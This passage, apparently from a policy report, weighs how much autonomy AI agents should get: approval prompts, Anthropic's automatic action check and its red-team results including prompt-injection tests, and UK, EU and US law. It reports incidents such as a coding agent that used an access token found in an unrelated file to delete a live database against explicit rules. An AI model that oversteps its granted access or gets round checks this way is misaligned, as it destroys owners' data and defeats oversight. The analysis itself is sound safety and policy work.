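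The testers' results suggest that the clerk may miss most of the refund agent's wrong drafts. If the clerk caught only 13.6 per cent of them, 600 drafts without a correction would show only that the error rate was below about 3.7 per cent, which is three times the shop's break-even rate. But the check's 89 per cent doesn't apply to refunds, because a command to wipe a database looks dangerous, whereas an $80 refund looks the same whether or not the customer is lying. A vendor's check could stop a payment to the wrong card, but it would need the shop's records to judge the customer's story.

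### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. An AI model scored each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious from 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity.

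These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so a difference in how often sessions were flagged in each mode could produce the whole gap. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the rate would be 6.3 per cent. If they flagged 2,625 auto sessions, perhaps because blocked actions make a flag more likely, the rate would be 2.4 per cent. The percentages would match Anthropic's even though both modes were equally harmful. The company could largely settle this by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode and how many it flagged.

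Auto mode was still optional in those months, so users also chose their mode, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each of the agent's steps himself. An agent can delete rows from a live database only in a session that has access to one, so if such sessions are more often manual, manual approval will look more harmful even when the people doing it are careful.

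The production figures are therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, but they count against the fear that removing the prompts would lead to a surge of serious damage.

### Tests by outsiders

Two outside firms tried to defeat auto mode at Anthropic's request, but neither compared it with human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's check against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improvement on the unseen attacks matters most, because a vendor can patch the examples it has been shown.

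The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, without the check. The models' own resistance therefore explains most of the result, and the test could show very little about what the check adds.

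The results for OpenAI's coding product, Codex, are more useful on that point. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83 per cent when OpenAI's automatic review was on. The review thus stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The figures date from July, and OpenAI released a new version of the review soon afterwards.

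None of these tests covers isolation, which doesn't depend on human or automatic judgement. A firm can run the agent in an isolated environment, as GovTech does, where its mistakes can't affect anything important. Anthropic rates this approach as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability and many tasks need access to outside systems.

### Why let vendors decide?

A vendor sees patterns that no single customer could. Suppose the refund agent's vendor has 1,000 customers that, like the shop, each make 100 refunds a month. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 refunds would appear about ten times a month across all customers, but any one shop would wait more than eight years on average to see it. The vendor would still have to find out about these failures, and a shop can't report an overpayment it never notices.

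Vendors can also build what they learn into default controls. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and used it to design auto mode's default rules, which block more than 20 kinds of action, including mass deletion, disabling security logs, and searching for passwords that the user never mentioned. The check applies these rules equally strictly however many commands the agent has issued that day.

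Few customers could build such a check themselves. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had started on one. His prototype sent each action to a small AI model, approved the routine 90 per cent automatically, and passed the sensitive ones to a person. He shelved it when auto mode came out. A small retailer would never have tried to build one, and since August Anthropic has included the check in the price of its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

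### Why not leave it to them?

Vendors gain when agents work longer without people. Vorwerck reports that Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also advertises that business-plan users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more sets of code changes, though keen developers may be both more productive and quicker to adopt a new feature. This doesn't mean the safety results are wrong, but a company with a commercial reason to remove the prompts chose what to test, which results to publish, and what to compare them with.

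The vendor also doesn't know which systems a customer's agent will work with, so Anthropic starts with a narrow default. At first the check treats only the agent's working folder and the online repositories linked to that project's code as trusted, and Anthropic leaves customers to add their own systems. Until a company does so, the agent can't even save a file to the company's own cloud storage.

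Local knowledge can also lead customers to set tighter limits. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager in charge of the rollout stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people, such as emails. The engineer at Nuro switches back to manual review before the agent posts comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic's default focuses on preventing data destruction and leaked secrets, but these customers also worried about what an agent might say to a colleague in their name.

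Vendors misjudge their own agents as well. Anthropic's log includes cases in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, or tried to alter the structure of a live database. These happened to people who should know the product's weaknesses better than any customer. In a later case, auto mode stopped an agent inside Anthropic from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and cancelling training jobs on hundreds of processors, but someone had given the agent enough access to do both.

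Finally, a vendor's ordinary software update can change how much a customer's agent may do on its own. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that could continue without the user if they didn't answer its question within 60 seconds. In *Claude Code*, a developer's reconstruction of the episode, Alders (2026) found that the documentation didn't describe the change until after the release. Customers can turn off automatic updates, but in Claude Code this also stops plugin updates, and they would first have to know that the change was coming.

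## What does existing law require of those who let agents act?

If a vendor's update loosens an agent's permissions and the agent then wrongly refuses a customer's refund, British consumer law holds the shop responsible. Most of the law that applies to agents likewise determines who is responsible for the result and leaves firms to decide how much the agent does alone. The exceptions mostly concern decisions that can seriously hurt the person affected, such as a job applicant or a patient.

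### Britain: the firm answers for its agent

British regulators apply existing laws to AI agents. Four of them work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement on personal agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They hold that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026). The statement creates no new duties but refers firms to the consumer, data protection, financial and other laws that already bind them.

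On 16 November the same regulators sent ministers a joint letter, published by the DRCF (2026), about personal agents that were close to launch. KBY Technologies reports that they expect firms to meet their legal obligations before launch, to guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations, and to keep users in control. Firms must also assess later changes to a product against the same requirements, so a vendor that launched a cautious agent would have to check it again before loosening its limits. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open". He adds that no senior figure in government has yet published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf.

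The CMA can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the firm may also have to compensate customers. Suppose the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds, at $80 each, amount to a tenth of its sales. Its turnover is then $96 million a year, and the maximum fine is $9.6 million. A 1 per cent yearly chance of that fine has an expected cost of $96,000 a year, which is more than the roughly $72,000 the promotion saves before the cost of the supervisor's check. However, actual fines may be far below the maximum, and the CMA has to learn of the problem first.

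In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA told firms to keep "a human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent's decisions are correct. A strict reading could require a person to approve every refund, though regular review seems to be enough, because the phrase comes in a passage about monitoring and the CMA's own refund example calls only for regular review. Checking a weekly sample would probably satisfy that, if the sample is well chosen. The supervisor in the example checks only refunds that the agent has paid, so the shop would have to sample refusals too to find customers whom the agent wrongly turned away.

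In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, the FCA looks more closely at how a firm manages its agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the agent or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks this creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. A bank that had tested its agent only in calm markets would struggle to show which controls would work under stress.

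The FCA has not prescribed a single level of autonomy. Its guidance for consumers describes two alternative ways to give an agent authority, which are approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that on 30 November the FCA added examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

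Licensing is a firmer restriction. A company may need FCA authorisation before its agent gives financial advice, arranges credit or provides payment services, and calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt it. A vendor may need no licence for an agent that only explains loans, but may need one once the agent can arrange them. In that case the FCA decides whether the vendor may give the agent that ability. But the licensing requirement depends on the activity, and doesn't by itself settle whether a person must approve each loan application.

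### The EU: oversight of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only *high-risk* systems. These include safety components of some regulated products, such as lifts, and systems meant for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include choosing job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits.

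Article 14 of the Act requires vendors to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, with measures that suit its risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

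An agent can meet most of these requirements without asking for approval of each action. At Feng and colleagues' observer level, the user has only a log and an off-switch. That would probably fall short, because the user can't override individual decisions. If the deployer could also correct those decisions in time, the agent might comply while acting alone. Article 14 therefore sets a minimum for human control that firms can meet at several autonomy levels.

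The Article's one strict approval rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control where two confirmations would be disproportionate.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the vendor's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

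The duty to follow instructions gives some of the vendor's limits the force of law. If a recruitment agent's instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, an employer that skips this step breaks the Act even if the software allows it. Vendors can therefore impose a limit without building it into the product. They could also write very cautious instructions to protect themselves, knowing that customers won't follow them.

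#### Which agents and from when?

Annex III does not list refund handling, so Articles 14 and 26 would not cover the refund agent. The same retailer's recruitment agent would normally be high-risk, even if it made fewer decisions each month.

If the vendor's intended use matches nothing on the list in Annex III, the system is not high-risk under that annex, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). But a deployer can make the system high-risk by changing its use. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general office agent to rank job applicants can take on the vendor's duties as well as its own. A small employer could do this with one paragraph of instructions and never realise that it had become a provider of a high-risk system.

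A firm also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent reads CVs, another scores them and a third directs the other two, the draft guidelines count all three as one high-risk system, according to Enzai, a company that sells AI governance software. ExxonMobil's review of its sensor-repair agent similarly gave the whole agent a higher capability rating than any of its components. A recruiter's approval doesn't remove the high-risk classification either. Arthur Cox describes human oversight as something the Act requires of high-risk systems, so the approval helps the vendor comply.

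The guidelines are not binding, but market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's interpretation, as the compliance company Secure Privacy points out, and a firm that departs from it will need documented good reasons. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the same dates. For now, an employer that lets an agent reject applicants doesn't have to meet Articles 14 and 26, but it does have to comply with an older law.

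### Decisions about people

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The duty to respect this right falls on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a business agent, this is usually the deployer.

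This rule does limit the autonomy level, because it can stop an agent from taking the decision alone. But a firm may still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must let the person put their case, challenge the decision and have a human step in. A lender with valid consent can therefore let an agent refuse loans and involve a human only when an applicant objects. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

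Article 22 may still apply to a decision even if a person clicks "approve". In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities required meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. This can be hard to achieve, as Anthropic's testers showed when they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A recruiter who confirms 400 rejections an hour has the authority to change them but can't have considered them properly. An employer that relies on such approvals may be making solely automated decisions without knowing it.

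In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An outside company that runs a scoring agent can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even though its customer formally makes the decision.

It is harder to say whether Article 22 covers refunds. Few people would call the loss of $50 significant, and a customer who is refunded in full has nothing to contest. Refusing a refund the customer is legally owed could arguably count as a legal effect, although the customer keeps the right to claim it. The case for applying Article 22 would be much stronger if the agent also closed accounts it flagged for suspected fraud. A retailer in the EU would be prudent to give its agent more freedom to pay refunds than to refuse them.

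Britain has loosened its version of the EU's limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms automate most significant decisions about people if they tell those affected and offer a human review on request. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. An agent that rejects job applicants on its own could therefore be legal in Britain but illegal in Germany.

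### The United States: agents as tools

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban covers most companies, whether they build agents or use them. It doesn't specify how much an agent may do on its own, but a vendor would be deceiving customers if it advertised that its agent always asks before a purchase and the agent didn't. Openly selling an agent that never asks would not be deceptive on that point.

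The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that an agent can be an independent actor. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (reported in Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Ferguson argued that when AI companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what somebody told it to do. He wants to use the FTC's existing powers, and thought, for example, that the agency might be able to act against AI developers under the powers it uses when firms don't report data breaches. His remarks indicate how the agency may act but have no legal force.

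Brinsa, a consultant, tests this view against an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 the company's coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database, which also erased the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

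The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, so Ferguson's claim that agents do what people tell them doesn't fit this case. His conclusion about responsibility may still hold, because the agent stayed within the access that the token gave it, somebody had left that token where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform accepted the deletion without a second step. But calling the agent a tool doesn't help an investigator divide the blame among PocketOS, the maker of the coding tool, the model's developer and the cloud company.

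Ferguson's earlier positions suggest he would not hold vendors liable for everything their customers do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing service that could generate consumer reviews. He thought the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. In the same dissent, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which had misled consumers about what its AI could do. Under this approach, a vendor risks more by exaggerating how safely its agent works alone than by letting customers switch off the approval prompts.

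The FTC can set much stricter limits for a single company. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and that staff had followed, searched or accused some of them. The ban came only after Rite Aid had used the technology for years, and it did not apply to other retailers.

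#### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These laws apply to the models' developers, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. None of the three laws covers the retailer or a small vendor that builds a refund agent on somebody else's model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

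None of the three determines which everyday actions an agent may take without approval. SB 53 comes closest, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be theft if a human did it. But the definition applies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. At $80 each, the refund agent would have to make 12.5 million wrong payments to reach that sum. SB 53 also requires the developer's plan to cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

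California's SB 1120 directly restricts autonomy. Since 2025, health insurers there may not let an AI system refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified health professional must make that decision. The law doesn't similarly prevent insurers from automating approvals, so it treats permission to refuse care separately from permission to approve it.

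### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's framework for agentic AI has no penalties, but it gives firms more practical advice about permissions than most of the binding laws do. IMDA recommends that a firm assess an agent's risks before deployment, restrict its tools and access, and name the people responsible for it. IMDA also advises the firm to decide in advance when the agent must stop for approval, for example before it permanently deletes data or makes a payment. It leaves the exact thresholds to the firm.

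Singapore's framework can be this detailed partly because it is voluntary. A payment rule that makes sense for a bank would be a nuisance for a vending-machine company, which can ignore it. A careless bank can also ignore the rule, unless a financial regulator, a customer or an insurer holds the bank to the same standard. Firms must still meet their duties under Singapore's other laws.

### How much does the law leave to firms?

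The answer depends heavily on what the agent does:

| Action | May the agent take it without a person's approval? |
|---|---|
| Pay a $50 refund in Britain | Yes, but the shop must monitor the agent and answer for its mistakes |
| Arrange a loan for a British consumer | Possibly, but the company behind the agent may need a licence |
| Reject a job applicant in the EU | Only under one of the GDPR's exceptions |
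| Act on a face match from a crowd in the EU | Not from December 2027, unless a waiver applies |
| Refuse care as medically unnecessary for a California health insurer | No |
| Make a payment for an Oklahoma state agency | No |

For ordinary commercial work, the law generally assigns responsibility and lets firms decide how much autonomy to give their agents. This is not true of some decisions about people's jobs, credit or health, or of Oklahoma's agencies, where the state is setting rules for its own AI agents.

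The strict rules all depend on the type of decision, not on how well the agent performs. A face-matching system with a perfect record would still need two people to confirm each match, whereas an untested agent may issue refunds if its owner accepts the risk. ExxonMobil and Microsoft Azure both allow for an agent to gain autonomy as the evidence improves. The laws have no such provision, and only a legislature or a regulator can relax them.

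Holding firms responsible afterwards spares the regulator from having to understand each shop's systems. The shop can choose its own limit and pay for its mistakes. This works reasonably well when the victim notices the loss and has a reason to pursue it. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses $30 may simply give up, and 1,000 such customers may never discover one another. The CMA could act for all of them, but only if complaints or the shop's records reveal the pattern.

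The DRCF's March 2026 paper on the future of agentic AI records that some businesses want legal duties to fit what a system does and how autonomous it is, according to the law firm Wiggin. They oppose a simple division between agents and other software. The paper has a five-step scale of autonomy, which Ashurst, another law firm, lists as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. These names describe the agent, whereas Feng and colleagues use "operator" and "collaborator" for the user, so the same word can mean high autonomy on one scale and low autonomy on the other. The regulators wrote the paper to inform debate, and a firm takes on no new duty merely by moving its agent up the DRCF's scale.

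## How would a legal standard for agent authorisation work?

Existing laws mostly hold a firm responsible for its agent or reserve certain decisions for people. They rarely set out what a firm could show to earn its agent more freedom. A legal standard for authorisation could do that, or could at least settle who must give permission and how anyone would check it. The main options differ widely:

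| Option | Who decides | On what evidence | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | An outside body, on a level the vendor proposes | The vendor's case and private tests | Left open |
| Identity standard | The deployer | Proof of who authorised the agent, and for what | Other systems refuse the agent |
| Continuous authorisation | The deployer, within any legal limits | Current records of the agent and its surroundings | The agent loses permission automatically |
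| Register of agents | The state decides which agents to list | The firm's own description | Whatever penalty the law sets |
| Approval rule for named actions | The legislature | None about the particular agent | Whatever penalty the law sets |

Oklahoma already uses a register and an approval rule for its own agencies. Certificates and continuous authorisation are research proposals, and the American work on identity is voluntary.

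### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who devised the five levels from operator to observer, propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. It would be stored with the agent's data, so a payments agent, for example, could read it before taking instructions from the refund agent.

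To get a certificate, the vendor gives the body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks the vendor to change the agent or the argument.

The vendor chooses the autonomy level, and the certifying body checks only whether the agent stays within it. Level 5 is the highest, so no agent can exceed it and there is nothing to check. A vendor could therefore get a level 5 certificate for a reckless agent, unless the law also required the agent to be good at its job.

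The test that Feng and colleagues suggest includes a pass mark. Suppose it is 98 per cent of 600 sample refunds. The agent first handles them all without help, and if it reaches 98 per cent, it is rated at observer level. If it gets only 96 per cent, it repeats the round with a tester who approves or rejects its proposals. If it still falls short, the tester answers its questions in the next round, and so on down to operator level. The agent's level is the one at which it first passes.

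This shows how much help the agent needs, but not whether it will wait for that help. An agent that scores 96 per cent alone and 99 per cent with approvals rates as approver level, even if it paid out the wrong refunds in the first round without asking anybody. The vendor would need separate evidence that the agent always asks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it skips approval in fewer than one payment in 1,000, testers would have to watch about 3,000 payments and see no skips. A payment system that blocks every unapproved payment would be much easier to certify, because an inspector could examine the block itself.

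#### The cost of monthly updates

Any change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the vendor must then repeat the procedure. Feng and colleagues give the examples of adding a tool that can alter a database and moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

They also acknowledge that the test can take a lot of work, since an agent at operator level needs five rounds. Testers can reduce the work by starting at the level they expect and then repeating the test with less help. For an approver-level agent, that means one round with approvals and one without.

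An agent updated monthly would need 24 rounds a year, or 14,400 sample refunds. A person would review half of them, which would cost $7,200 at the clerk's rate of $1 each. That is affordable because refunds are quick to check. If each case took an engineer half an hour at $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $360,000 a year, before the certifying body's fees. A vendor with 1,000 customers could recover that by charging each one $360, whereas a vendor with 20 customers would need to charge $18,000. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) makes the general point that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms.

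Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. If certification took six weeks, each monthly version would be out of date before its certificate arrived. The vendor would have to hold back every version, including any security fixes, or let customers run uncertified agents.

Feng and colleagues would allow a faster renewal for minor updates. But somebody has to decide which updates are minor, and the amount of changed code is a poor guide. The update that let Claude Code continue when a user didn't answer within 60 seconds could have looked minor to a programmer, but it changed what the agent did without permission. The body that grants renewals could also approve certain kinds of change in advance, as regulators do for some medical software.

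The environment causes a similar difficulty. If each of the refund agent's 1,000 customers counted as a separate environment, the vendor would need 12,000 renewals a year. If a body tested one standard set-up instead, it would miss faults caused by a customer's own software, like the ticketing problem in the Canadian guide.

Vendors could also use a product's settings to get around a certificate. A coding agent that asks before each action might qualify for approver level, but its users could then switch to a mode with almost no checks. The certificate would have to cover the loosest setting available to customers, or the product would have to block any setting that gives the agent more autonomy than the certificate allows.

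Feng and colleagues propose no penalty for running an agent above its certified level. A legislature that adopted their proposal would have to add one and decide whether it applies to the vendor or the deployer.

#### Could outsiders do the testing?

Recent arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI show that outsiders can get close access to an AI company's work. *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

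This weakens the objection that vendors could never let outsiders examine confidential systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic both chose their assessors and agreed to the terms. Each OpenAI assessor works within an agreed scope, and Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. A vendor that expected a bad result would have little reason to volunteer. A certifying body would therefore need a legal right of access and the power both to publish reports and to refuse certificates.

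If several bodies could issue certificates, vendors might also look for the most lenient one. Feng and colleagues allow for-profit issuers, which would depend on the vendors' fees.

The state could not easily provide as much expertise as six people at one developer for every firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model. A refund agent needs much less scrutiny than a new frontier model, but its assessors would also need access to the shops that use it, because assessors at the model's developer would probably never see how a retailer had connected the agent to its accounts.

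### Proving who authorised an action

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the narrower problem of how a computer system can determine which agent is making a request and on whose authority. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how firms can apply existing identity standards to agents.

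NIST launched a broader programme the same month. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it promises support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary, and the National Law Review takes "industry-led" to mean that NIST intends to coordinate firms rather than give them orders. A deployer would therefore still decide what its agent may do.

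#### Credentials, delegation and logs

Developers often give an agent an *API key*, a long password that works for anyone who holds it and usually gives access to everything a service offers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns against this practice and against letting agents use people's passwords. If an agent uses a clerk's password, the payment system can't distinguish the two, so nobody can later tell which of them made a payment.

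A *scoped credential* allows much less. The refund agent's credential might work only for refunds of up to $200, to the card used for the purchase, within the next five minutes. NIST points out that firms can already issue short-lived, narrow credentials with established standards such as OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to share access without sharing a password. Another technique ties a credential to its rightful holder, so a thief who copies it can't use it.

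PocketOS's coding agent accidentally wiped the company's live database. A token that had expired, or that didn't permit deletion, would have stopped it, however badly the agent had misunderstood its task.

Each time one agent delegates a task to another, the credential it passes on needs to grant narrower authority than its own. Suppose the retailer authorises the refund agent to pay up to $200, and the refund agent asks a payments agent to return $80 for one order. The payments agent should receive authority to return only that $80 for that order. If it then tries to send $120, the payment system can check the chain of credentials and refuse. NIST mentions a specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry such limits from one agent to the next.

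The log should then record the retailer's permission, the refund agent's request and the payments agent's action separately. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two cybersecurity and identity coalitions told NIST that firms must be able to reconstruct a failure and distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. Without such a record, PocketOS and its suppliers might never settle whose permission the agent was using.

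#### What NIST has issued since

The February paper attracted more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a NIST talk in November. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Six weeks later it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post in its series on agent identity. It has also released a summary of the comments, but the responsible NIST centre's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still describes the demonstration as a potential project and invites more comments.

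The February paper also left for later a large group of agents, those that arrive from untrusted outside sources. Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside organisations, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The project would give little help to a shop that wants to know whether a message came from a customer or from the customer's personal agent. NIST reports that work on credentials for consumers' agents is still at an early stage.

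#### Why a valid credential isn't enough

Suppose the refund agent pays $180 to a customer who lied about a broken kettle. Its credential was valid, the amount was under the limit, and the complete log proves that the retailer let the agent make this kind of payment. Whether the retailer should have allowed such payments depends on the agent's error rate, the amount of fraud, and how well a clerk would have done instead.

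A recorded human approval has the same weakness. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and even a perfect log would have recorded it as properly authorised. NIST compares this to attacks that send a victim repeated login requests until the victim taps "approve". It warns that too many prompts can undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

Booth and colleagues ask how a firm can give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. This is close to the question of how much autonomy to grant, and identity standards alone aren't enough to answer it. Several readers made similar points in the comments on NIST's post. One of them, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies, argued that a system should also establish authority for each consequential action before it happens.

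Still, identity standards do well on most practical tests. A payment system can check a credential automatically, and the check works the same way if the firm relabels the agent as "workflow software". A firm can evade the standard by letting the agent log in as a clerk, but an auditor with access to the firm's systems has a fair chance of noticing, for example, that the clerk's account issues refunds at 3 a.m. every night.

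The credential keeps working when the vendor replaces the model, so the shop does not have to repeat a test each month. But if the new model is worse, it still gets the old model's permissions.

### Permission that depends on current evidence

Under Shajari's November 2026 proposal for *continuous authorisation*, an agent keeps its permissions only while the evidence for them still applies. The organisation first sets the most authority the agent can have. Software then works out how much of that authority the current evidence supports, and recalculates when something relevant changes.

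A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it meets two conditions:

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the retailer has records of 600 error-free drafts from October. If the vendor replaces the model in November, the records are genuine and so remain valid, but they no longer apply because they describe the old model. The agent's $200 limit would fall to zero, and every refund would go to the clerk until the retailer had new evidence. The limit could then rise again, but never above the ceiling.

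Permissions can also change while an action is waiting. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that the system authorises under version 41 of the agent's permissions and then queues. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. A checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the order because it has the old version number, and the agent has to seek permission again. An ordinary system might send the order because of the earlier approval.

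Shajari tested the software only in trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that it can reduce permissions, restore them and reject outdated orders as designed, but not that real traders would lose less money. Shajari also accepts that writing a requirement into the system gives no protection if nobody can reliably observe whether the agent meets it. Refusing refunds fairly may be such a requirement, since the shop's records contain only the agent's reason and any complaint from the customer.

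A law could borrow from this technical design. Deployers would have to list in advance the conditions under which an agent may act alone, and would break the law if they let it keep acting alone after a condition failed. An inspector could check this by comparing the dates in the logs. Oklahoma already requires a somewhat similar review, done by hand, after an agent is changed.

The weak point of this standard is that a firm's list of conditions may be incomplete. A retailer that listed "same model" but nothing about fraud would keep its agent running while customers passed around a false story that worked on it. The regulator could require a minimum list, but it can't foresee every condition that matters to every shop. Firms would also have a reason to list as few conditions as possible, since each one could interrupt their business.

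Small firms would have particular trouble with frequent updates. If the vendor changed the model every month, a shop that needs six months to collect 600 drafts would never get its agent's permission back. The vendor could collect 600 drafts from its other customers within a day, but then somebody would have to judge whether drafts about shoe refunds are good evidence of how the agent would handle furniture refunds.

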